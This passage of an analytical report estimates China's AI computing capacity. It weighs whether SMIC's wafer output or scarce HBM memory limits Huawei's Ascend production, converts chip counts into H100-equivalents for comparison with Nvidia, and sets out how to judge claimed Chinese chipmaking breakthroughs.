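| 0.2 | 3,500 | 4,200 | 9,600 | 17,200 |
| 0.26 | 4,400 | 6,300 | 10,400 | 21,100 |
| 0.5 | 11,500 | 31,000 | 14,400 | 56,800 |

The 910C column is an upper limit because Huawei may still have some TSMC dies. But Huawei's 910B and 910C production from 2024 to 2026 would need roughly 3.8 million dies, and TSMC supplied about 2.9 million, so at least 900,000 must come from SMIC.

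At the lower defect densities, Huawei could easily meet its needs with 45,000 wafers a month, but barely or not at all with 20,000. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a column on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, gives Huawei 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and Cambricon 11%. If capacity was 45,000 wafers a month, Huawei's share would be about 19,000, close to the totals in the first two rows. However, Huawei may have ordered only as many wafers as it had memory for, so its share does not show how many it could get.

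SMIC is also no longer the only source. Huawei is adding two plants of its own, and Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. These plants could raise national output in later years without any change in SMIC's accounts.

### Counting the memory

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production in 2026 by asking how many chips each source of memory could support:

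| Chip | Number | Memory | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | Huawei's reported plan |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | Stock left after 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | Forecasts of memory wafers |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | Distributors' unusual revenue |

Epoch AI's median estimate of the total is 1.5 million. Even at the extremes of its ranges, Huawei's output would equal 6% of Nvidia's in computing power rather than just under 4%, so Epoch AI does not expect the true total to be several times higher.

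Half of the total, the 750,000 950PRs, is a production target that Huawei reportedly set, not a calculation of supply. Epoch AI checked only that CXMT produced enough ordinary low-power memory for hundreds of thousands of them. It notes that the Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, but both totals may come from the same company plans.

The 910C figure is easier to check. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80%, or 10.4 million, of the 13 million HBM stacks stockpiled before the US control. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C uses eight. If a fifth of the stacks were lost in packaging, making 300,000 of the 910B and 610,000 of the 910C in late 2024 and 2025 would have used 7.6 million. At the same loss rate, the remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 accounts for another 150,000, because it let Huawei save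 part of its stockpile for 2026.

A small change in Huawei's share of the stockpile greatly changes how much is left. If Huawei got 70% instead of 80%, the remaining stock would support 150,000 910Cs instead of 280,000. With 90%, it would support 410,000.

This arithmetic also casts doubt on US officials' conclusion in late 2025 that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Two million would need 16 million memory stacks even with no packaging losses, more than China's stockpile at its peak. The logic dies for two million would take about 20,000 wafers a month at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, which is within Patel and colleagues' capacity figures. The officials may therefore have counted logic dies without checking whether China had enough memory.

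For the 950DT, Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis' forecast that CXMT would raise the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It assumes Huawei gets three-quarters of that output, plus everything from XMC, a Chinese memory maker about a tenth as productive. It also assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only in December and that it takes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip. These two timing assumptions reduce the number of 950DTs that Chinese HBM could support in 2026 from nearly a million to 240,000.

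The result also depends on which version of the 950DT Huawei makes. Epoch AI assumes a version with 96 gigabytes of memory, in four stacks of eight dies each, because CXMT is more likely to succeed in making eight-die stacks than twelve-die stacks. If Huawei made only the 144-gigabyte version, the same supply of memory would be enough for 160,000 chips.

The estimate for smuggled memory, which is based on distributors' revenue, is the weakest. Epoch AI's assumed price works out at about $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack. That fits the account of a Shenzhen broker quoted in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), who remembered paying "several hundred dollars" a year earlier for HBM3E, an advanced type. By November 2026, the broker's price was about $4,000. If distributors' prices have risen as much, the same revenue now represents less than a tenth as much memory. But the error would affect at most 80,000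 chips.

### Chinese HBM and Huawei's own design

Making 240,000 950DTs depends on CXMT producing good HBM in volume by about the middle of 2026, which recent reports make doubtful. Tom's Hardware reported that CXMT planned to begin mass production of HBM3, the generation after the 910C's memory, during the year and had already sent samples to Huawei. Later, an industry source quoted in Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* said the schedule "keeps being pushed back" and that mass production in 2026 looked unlikely. Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* on 25 November 2026 that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

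If Chinese HBM contributes nothing in 2026, Epoch AI's total falls from 1.5 million to 1.26 million. The missing chips would probably appear in 2027 instead, because CXMT's wafers and machines would still exist.

Huawei says the 950DT and 950PR use HBM of its own design, called HiZQ 2.0 and HiBL 1.0 respectively. Tom's Hardware names CXMT as Huawei's partner in developing them, but Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) notes that Huawei has not explained where or how the memory is made. A new design does not add factory capacity, so Huawei still needs a company to make the memory, and CXMT is the obvious candidate. Huawei could also be putting its own label on memory that contains foreign dies. Taking a 950DT apart could show whether it is.

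The 950DT's four memory stacks together deliver 4 terabytes a second, or one terabyte each, while the HBM3 standard allows a maximum of about 0.82. CXMT could therefore succeed in making ordinary HBM3 and still not meet Huawei's specification. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports a further design with twice as many data pins in the same area as the Korean companies' current products. More pins can raise bandwidth without making each pin faster, which might suit a manufacturer with less advanced memory dies, but they also make the stack harder to connect.

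Huawei seems to expect the shortage to last. It has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to reporting by The Information that Stan summarises. It has asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

### Whether memory or SMIC runs out first

Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both consider HBM the main constraint. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei would have enough dies for more than five million 910Cs in 2026, but that CXMT would make only about two million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They also pointed out that Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM control in the 2025 trade talks, but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

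Many people in the industry instead see SMIC as the bottleneck. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity a more immediate problem than chip design. Tom's Hardware says Huawei's ability to fill its orders depends on SMIC, and expects even 750,000 950PRs to fall short of demand. None of these reports compares SMIC's capacity with the supply of memory, so they show that SMIC's capacity is tight but not that it runs out before memory does.

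SMIC's own announcements do not settle the matter either. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). But most of its capacity is for older chips, so the company as a whole could be nearly full while its 7 nm lines had room, or the reverse. In November SMIC said AI chip supply would stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*), but a memory shortage would also cause that.

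Prices are better evidence. In September 2026, people familiar with the matter told Reuters about these increases:

| Chip | Earlier price, yuan | Price in September 2026, yuan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Not given | Above 250,000 (about $37,000) | Up 20–50% in two months |
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000 in January | Above 110,000 | Up about 22% |
| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 in January | Above 80,000 | Up about 33% |
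| Cambricon 690 | Not given | Not given | Up 20–30% in two months |

The sources blamed the cost of HBM, which Chinese buyers obtain on the grey market for several times the price paid elsewhere. At $4,000 a stack, the memory in a 96-gigabyte 950DT would cost $16,000, more than two-fifths of the chip's price. Because HBM is scarce worldwide, the premium is better evidence than the price itself that Chinese chipmakers are short of memory rather than dies. A Chinese company would be unlikely to pay that premium unless it had dies waiting for memory. Huawei's request that customers bring their own memory also suggests that it has dies to spare, since extra memory would not help a company that had run out of them.

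The 950PR's price rose faster than the 910C's, which an HBM shortage cannot directly explain if Epoch AI is right that the 950PR contains no true HBM. If SMIC had millions of spare dies, Huawei could pair them with the 950PR's slower memory and sell more of the chips at $12,000 each. Huawei apparently does not make enough of them to meet demand, so spare dies are probably much scarcer than the 7.7 million packages in the first calculation suggest.

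The 950PR's price could have other explanations. Customers who cannot get a 950DT may buy 950PRs instead. Ordinary memory is also in short supply, and Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* quoted a source who said CXMT's plants in Hefei and Beijing were already running at full capacity. Packaging could also be the limit. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported in September 2025 that Huawei's shortages that year were partly due to the difficulty of joining two dies in one package. No public source gives China's capacity for this kind of packaging, so the third term in the formula is mostly guesswork.

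The evidence best fits an explanation in which different bottlenecks limit different chips. HBM most likely limits production of the 950DT and the 910C, while SMIC's capacity, packaging or ordinary memory limits production of the 950PR. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out by August. Epoch AI acknowledges that its forecasts based on Chinese HBM are upper limits if logic or packaging runs out first.

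Inventories of unfinished parts would be better evidence of what limits production. Huawei should be accumulating tested dies if memory is the constraint, and memory if SMIC's die production is. Huawei publishes neither figure, but Cambricon, a listed company, reports its inventories, and a breakdown into bare dies, memory and finished chips would help a great deal. Analysts could also track sales of finished chips after a large delivery of HBM. If sales rise within a few months, memory was the limit; otherwise, dies or packaging were.

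The American rule of November 2026 may make SMIC's capacity matter more from 2027. Patel and colleagues had argued that Chinese phone makers' access to TSMC left SMIC free to make more AI chips. The rule restricts that access for Chinese designs at 16 nm and below. The Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, reported on 28 November that designers without a US classification for a new chip must wait for a licence or look for a factory in mainland China. Any 7 nm phone or car chips that move to SMIC use wafers that could have gone to AI chips.

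### Cambricon and the other designers

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, but an estimate of its output leaves out China's other designers. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon to have 56% of China's AI server market in 2026. Chips that internet companies design for themselves would have another 23%, and foreign suppliers would have 21%, down from 34% in 2025. Even if Huawei had the whole 56%, its share of the Chinese-designed part would be only 71%. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing production at 80%, which looks high by comparison, although TrendForce's figures are for the server market rather than production.

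Cambricon reportedly wants to make 500,000 chips in 2026, about four times as many as in 2025. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's N+2 process could sharply limit this growth. With 11% of SMIC's advanced capacity, Cambricon would have 5,000 to 6,600 wafers a month, depending on whether total capacity is 45,000 or 60,000. If all its chips used two dies as large as the 910C's, with 0.26 defects per square centimetre, it could make about 340,000 to 450,000 chips a year. Smaller dies, or one die per chip, would make the target achievable. Tom's Hardware sees the target as a test of how many AI chips SMIC can produce.

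Memory could be a bigger obstacle for Cambricon. The company's new 690 chip joins two dies and carries 196 gigabytes of HBM3, according to the brokerage Guohai Securities, cited in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. Each 690 therefore needs about twice as much memory as the smaller 950DT. On Epoch AI's assumptions, even if Cambricon got the entire quarter of CXMT's HBM that does not go to Huawei in 2026, it could make only about 35,000 of these chips with it. The company must have a stockpile, buy smuggled memory or rely mostly on older chips that need less. Guohai says mass production of the 690 began early in 2026, though Cambricon had not formally launched the chip by September.

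Smaller designers are also selling chips in large numbers. Iluvatar CoreX is due to supply ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with 100,000 chips in 2026, twice the earlier plan, according to one of Reuters' sources. Iluvatar had to give up chips it had set aside for itself. MetaX, Moore Threads, Biren and Enflame also sell AI chips, and Alibaba and Baidu design their own.

These companies' targets and Huawei's add up to well over two million chips for 2026, but that sum is misleading because the companies compete for the same supplies. At least 15 designers want SMIC's 7 nm wafers, and most of them want the same HBM, so one company's success may reduce another's output. An extra thousand SMIC wafers for Cambricon would increase China's total output of AI chips only if those wafers would otherwise have gone to phones or waited for memory.

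Some of these chips also come from foreign factories. Shares in several Chinese designers fell after the November rule took effect. The Economic Observer reported drops of 20% for Enflame on 19 November and almost 25% for Biren on 25 November. Investors evidently feared that some designers would lose their foundries or have to queue at SMIC. Enflame and Iluvatar said production was normal.

### Output to 2030

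Epoch AI also forecasts what Huawei could make if it had only Chinese HBM. It assumes CXMT's HBM output rises from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028, while Huawei's share falls from 75% to 65% as other designers grow. Huawei could then make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about a million chips if the Ascend 960 is twice as fast as the 950, as planned. That would be roughly four times the number Chinese HBM supports in the 2026 estimate, but fewer chips than Huawei's expected total for 2026, because the forecast excludes the stockpile of foreign HBM and the 950PR.

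CXMT's expansion may go faster or slower than that. CXMT and YMTC, another Chinese memory maker, are building new plants due to start volume production around 2027, and YMTC plans to use about half of its plant for the kind of memory that HBM requires. But the new plants could make ordinary memory instead of HBM, since it is easier to produce and very profitable during a worldwide shortage.

Epoch AI works through an optimistic case for 2030 in which China's memory makers start two million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be roughly 3 to 4.5 million chips, because Epoch AI assumes each would be eight times as fast as the 950, or about as fast as four H100s. Huawei has not published specifications for the chip, so Epoch AI calls the calculation one scenario.

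That case probably understates the difficulty of making enough logic dies. SMIC's next process is expected to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. If speed grows only with the number of transistors, an eightfold increase in speed would take nearly seven times as much silicon, or about 13 dies the size of the 950's in each package. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre and an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would need 65,000 to 97,000 wafers a month for those chips alone. Better circuit design could reduce that number, but packaging yield would probably fall with so many dies. If each part had a 98% chance of surviving assembly, 89% of packages with two dies and four memory stacks would work, but only 71% of those with 13 dies and four stacks.

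SMIC reportedly hopes to reach 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, which would be plenty for Huawei's AI chips. If it reached only 100,000, those chips would need most of SMIC's advanced capacity. SMIC would then be the main limit on AI chip production if Chinese HBM were plentiful.

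## Turning chip counts into computing capacity

Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026 combines fast and slow chips. The Ascend 910C is the faster of the two main types, even though it is older. Analysts have to weight each chip by its speed to compare Huawei with Nvidia, or one year with another.

### From chips to H100-equivalents

A chip's usual weight is its TPP divided by the H100's TPP of 15,832. The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 8,000 and it counts as 0.505 of an H100. The 910C has no 8-bit mode. It performs about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 12,500 and it counts as 0.79 of an H100.

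| Chips made in 2026 | Number | H100-equivalents each | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950, both versions | 1.07 million | 0.505 | 540,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| All Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Huawei's total is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's. Using the same weights, Huawei's 800,000 chips in 2025 came to roughly 540,000 H100-equivalents, so its computing output rises by about 63% in 2026, while its chip count rises by 88%.

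Analysts' totals are comparable only if they measure chip speed at the same bit length. Epoch AI compares most chips at 8 bits, where Nvidia's B300 equals about 2.3 H100s. The regulatory formula uses the B300's 4-bit speed, which raises the figure to 3.4 H100s. Huawei's Ascend 950 equals 0.505 H100s either way, so switching to the regulatory formula makes Huawei look weaker relative to Nvidia.

### Why different chip counts give similar shares

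McGuire made his own comparison in December 2025. He assumed that half of Huawei's 2026 chips would be 910Cs and half 950s, and considered a median case and a deliberately high one. The H100-equivalents below come from applying the weights above to his chip counts.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | H100-equivalents | Nvidia chips | Huawei's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 1 million | 650,000 | 6.75 million | Under 3% |
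| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 5.9 million | Just under 4% |
| McGuire, high | 2 million | 1.3 million | 6.75 million | 4% or 5% |

McGuire gives both 4% and 5% for the high case in different places. These figures imply that Nvidia makes 26 to 32 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI expects, which is one reason his percentage stays low despite the larger number of Huawei chips. The other reason is that Nvidia's output is so large that another 500,000 Ascends add only about 1.3 percentage points when measured against 23 million H100-equivalents.

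Which chip count is correct therefore hardly affects the comparison with Nvidia. It matters much more to Chinese developers, who would get twice as much new computing capacity in McGuire's high case as in his median case.

McGuire expects Huawei's share to fall to 1% or 2% in 2027. In its forecast based on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI splits the gap with Nvidia into two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory factor falls to 11 as Chinese production grows, but the computing factor rises to 9, which leaves a gap of about 100 times. Extra memory would therefore do less each year to help Huawei close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

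### What rated speed leaves out

The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same processor dies and the same H100-equivalent score. But the 950DT reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second and the 950PR at 1.6, so the 950DT can produce text much faster for a single user. Huawei intends the 950PR for processing the user's prompt, which needs more arithmetic for each byte read than producing text does.

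Huawei compares better with Nvidia if chips are weighted by memory bandwidth. By that measure, its 2026 output equals about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's. Weighting by bandwidth changes the total for China's older imports far more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts Chinese companies' purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips at about 1.5 million and counts them as 224,000 H100-equivalents. By memory bandwidth, they equal about 1.8 million H100s. An estimate in H100-equivalents can therefore be reasonable for training but badly understate how many users China's chips can serve.

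Huawei compares less well on bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which would give it the same bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300. But the 950DT's reported price had passed $37,000 by September 2026, so the B300 would offer nearly twice the bandwidth per dollar to a buyer who could get one for $40,000.

Few measurements of actual performance are available. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with 79% according to the chips' ratings. The finding reportedly concerned running models, not training them. If every Ascend fell short of its rating by the same proportion, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 670,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.9% of Nvidia's rated output. But Nvidia's chips don't reach their rated speeds either, and one result for one chip is a weak basis for adjusting the figures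 for all the others.

Software can matter more than the difference between two chips. In SemiAnalysis measurements that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is less mature, so its customers probably get a smaller share of their chips' potential speed.

Training is harder still. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not get a training run to finish. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of V4's training; the model was released in April 2026. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" covers several stages. Pre-training, the first stage, uses trillions of tokens and is expensive, while later stages such as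 fine-tuning need much less computing. Huawei did not say which stage its chips had handled, so its announcement does not show that Ascends can pre-train a leading model.

### What CloudMatrix 384 gains and costs

Each of the 72 chips in Nvidia's Blackwell rack can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, but only about 100 to chips outside the rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects all 384 of its Ascend 910C chips at about 400 gigabytes per second each, using optical links between racks. A job that needs more than 72 chips can therefore send more of its data over fast links on Huawei's system.

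| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | About 300 | About 180 |
| Total memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | About 1,230 | About 580 |
| Link speed per chip, gigabytes per second | 400 | 900 |
| Approximate power, kilowatts | 580 | 145 |

On paper, CloudMatrix has 1.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia rack. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, citing SemiAnalysis, says it performs twice as well as the rack because the larger group of chips suits large models. This is plausible for models made of many "experts", of which only a few handle each token. Engineers can spread the experts across hundreds of chips, so that each chip holds fewer experts and reads less from memory.

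Semiconductor Engineering also says that CloudMatrix uses four times the power "for the same level of throughput". The figure makes more sense as a comparison of the two systems' total power. At 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, four times the rack's power is about 1.5 kilowatts per 910C, close to what an H100 needs. Taken literally, the statement would imply about 2.5 kilowatts. Based on the total-power comparison, CloudMatrix needs about 2.4 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing. Chinese operators can bear that more easily than American ones because power in China is cheaper and easier to get.

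The number of chips each system needs is a more serious drawback. Each uses 768 processor dies and 3,072 stacks of HBM, so all the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only about 1,120 systems. Linking chips helps a customer use them together, but it doesn't increase the country's total computing capacity.

Large systems also break down more often. Suppose each chip, with its connections, has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. A group of 72 would then have a 7% chance of at least one failure, and a group of 384 would have a 32% chance. Operators can keep spare chips and save their progress, but both use up capacity.

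Huawei planned to ship a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the end of 2026, with 8,192 Ascend 950s equal to about 4,100 H100s on paper. Huawei's advertised link speed works out at 1 terabyte per second in each direction, but that is how fast each chip can send data into the network. Chips at opposite ends of the system share connections with thousands of others and may exchange data far more slowly. Huawei has not published how fast one half of the system can exchange data with the other, which would show how much speed is lost to this sharing.

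### Production, stock and use

A year's chip production, the installed stock and the computing that companies can use are separate quantities, and a country's share of each can differ. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. With growth this fast, a country that makes a small share of new chips soon has a small share of the stock too, even if it bought heavily in the past.

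A purchased chip does not add to usable capacity until someone installs it. In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Their combined processing speed equals that of 600,000 H100s and exceeds that of all the foreign chips China had legally imported by the end of 2025. Running them would take about 840 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot power them.

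The sales figures suggest that far fewer H200s reached users. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $31,000 each, that would be nearly 80,000 chips. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and Washington had approved ten buyers, which is consistent with deliveries of up to 100,000. One quarter's revenue is much too small to account for the reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have sold some of those earlier or not yet counted them as revenue, or the reported figure may be too high.

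### China's usable capacity

ChinaTalk's spring 2026 estimate is the most complete public count. The table uses its figures except for diverted chips, for which it uses a later Epoch AI estimate that assumes more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

| Source of computing | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Counted to | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Mostly end of 2025 | Huawei adds about 880,000 in 2026 |
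| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | End of 2025 | Perhaps 100,000 H200s delivered |
| Diverted chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | End of 2025 | Smuggling continued in 2026 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Early 2026 | Large rentals restricted from November 2026 |
| Total | 3.05 million | About 2.4–4.3 million | | |

The range for the total is rough and assumes that the errors in the four rows are independent. ChinaTalk gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for its total of 2.8 million, apparently by adding up the low ends and the high ends separately. That range is too wide for 90% confidence unless all four estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction.

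Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the first row's total. Alibaba's chip unit comes next with 470,000 chips, but their combined computing capacity equals only about 70,000 H100s. If Huawei makes 80% of China's AI computing in 2026, as Epoch AI assumes, Chinese designers will add about 1.1 million H100-equivalents that year. That would more than double the first row's total, though not all of those chips will be running by December.

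Rented computing is the largest row and one of the least certain. King (2026) estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. The upper figure is all the computing that cloud companies could rent out after supplying the leading American AI developers, so it would leave nothing for other customers. King thinks the figure is probably near 670,000 if press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate is higher, partly because it allows for unreported rentals.

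Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Those chips provide more than forty times the amount of computing that has required a licence since November 2026. Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, so the total they rent depends heavily on how BIS treats existing contracts.

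Chinese companies can probably use rented chips in distant data centres for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the communication delay. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so it matters little if progress reports take a fraction of a second to reach an engineer in Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train language models in Southeast Asia. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are likely to be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

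### Checking the total from the demand side

A demand-side companion to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much computing Chinese AI services need. It begins with 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously to serve users. Chips in service are busy only part of the time, so the article divides by 55% and gets 431,000. It adds 128,000 for training, then divides the sum by 20%, the assumed share of all China's chips at work at any moment. The result is 2.8 million, almost the same as the supply-side count.

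The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the 20% assumption. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice, because the 431,000 already includes chips waiting for work. Training needs about 298 million chip-hours a year, or 34,000 chips running all the time. Adding those 34,000 to the 237,000 and dividing by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

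An official Chinese figure offers another check. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's supply-side article, reportedly put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, as Chinese official statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. The first three rows of the table, which cover chips inside China, add up to 2.0 million. The two totals are reasonably close, especially since an official count might leave out many smuggled chips.

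### Huawei against Nvidia is not China against the United States

Nvidia sells to customers all over the world, so not all of its output adds to American capacity. The United States also has large sources of computing besides Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, and nearly 4 million of that comes from chips it designed itself. Amazon also designs its own chips. China has other chip designers besides Huawei, and it also uses imported, smuggled and rented chips.

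China's share therefore depends on what an analyst counts:

| Comparison | China's or Huawei's share |
|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output, relative to Nvidia's | Just under 4% |
| World stock owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| World stock inside China, with smuggled chips, end of 2025 | About 10% |
| World stock that Chinese companies can use, including rented chips | About 15% |

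The last two rows compare the figures in the capacity table with a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents. All four figures are correct, but quoting the first as China's share of the world's AI computing understates the capacity available to Chinese companies by a factor of nearly four.

Rented chips also distort estimates of American computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI computing, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. Some of this is in other countries, and some of it serves Chinese customers. Even if these five companies owned every chip that Chinese companies rent, they would still have about 13 million H100-equivalents left, more than four times what all Chinese companies can use. That ratio is far smaller than the 26 to 1 between Nvidia and Huawei. Rhodium Group compares computing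 installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, and projects a ratio of 6 or 7 to 1 in 2027 unless the controls become much stricter.

China's computing capacity can grow quickly even as its share of the world total falls. The stock inside China was 2.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding 1.1 million H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips and 100,000 H200s would bring it to 3.2 million, before any new smuggling. But Nvidia alone is adding 23 million to a world stock of 20 million, which would reduce the share inside China from about 10% to about 7%.

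National totals are also a poor guide to what any one developer can do. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. China's 3 million are divided among ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and many others, and also run shopping recommendations and surveillance systems. The largest single data centre in December 2025, xAI's in Memphis, held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, McGuire notes. To match it, a Chinese company would need about 9% of all the computing available to the country's firms, on chips close enough together to train one model. Chips smuggled in lots of a few hundred and spread among dozens of buyers would be little help.

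## Judging whether a reported Chinese breakthrough matters

Forecasts of China's computing capacity assume that its factories will keep making chips in roughly the way they do now. Every few months someone reports an advance that could upset this assumption. Most of these reports are at least partly true, so an analyst has to work out how much the advance would change, and when. Five questions cover most cases:

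1. Who reports the advance, and what evidence have they shown?
2. Is it a prototype, a product that a customer has tested and accepted, or output in volume?
3. Does it add to whichever input limits production?
4. How many H100-equivalents would it add, and in which year?
5. What will Nvidia, TSMC and ASML have by then?

### The source and the stage

In 2025 the Hangzhou city government announced a lithography machine called Xizhi that could draw lines 8 nm wide, finer than ASML's standard EUV machine can print in one exposure. But Xizhi uses an electron beam, which draws a circuit point by point. At 100 million points a second, a single beam would need about four months to cover one 300-millimetre wafer with 8 nm points. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes such machines as useful for research and making masks, but far too slow to mass-produce chips.

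CSIS argues that Chinese cities, universities and companies exaggerate because good news wins them recognition and money from Beijing. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes a Korean professor who suspects the claims are also aimed at Washington, which may see less point in the controls if it believes China will succeed anyway. These motives are a good reason to wait for a teardown, a customer's order or audited sales before accepting a claim, though they do not make it false.

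The stage is easy to misread because "mass production" of a chipmaking machine can mean either that a toolmaker is building several of them or that a chipmaker is using them to make chips for sale. Qualification comes between the two and can take years, as a chip factory runs the machine on its own wafers until its engineers trust the results.

### Converting an advance into H100-equivalents

The production figures used earlier for Huawei's Ascend 950 give two rough conversion rates, assuming 0.2 defects per square centimetre, four memory stacks per chip and an 80% packaging yield.

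| Extra supply | Extra Ascend 950s a year | H100-equivalents | Relative to Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 SMIC wafers a month | 307,000 | 155,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 million HBM stacks a year | 200,000 | 101,000 | 0.4% |

Each row assumes that Huawei has enough of everything else.

One way to check a claim is to assume an exaggerated version of it and calculate the effect, as Epoch AI did for smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to only about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls this an implausible amount of smuggling, worth over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. It would cost more than $400 billion at the grey-market price that a Shenzhen broker quoted in November 2026.

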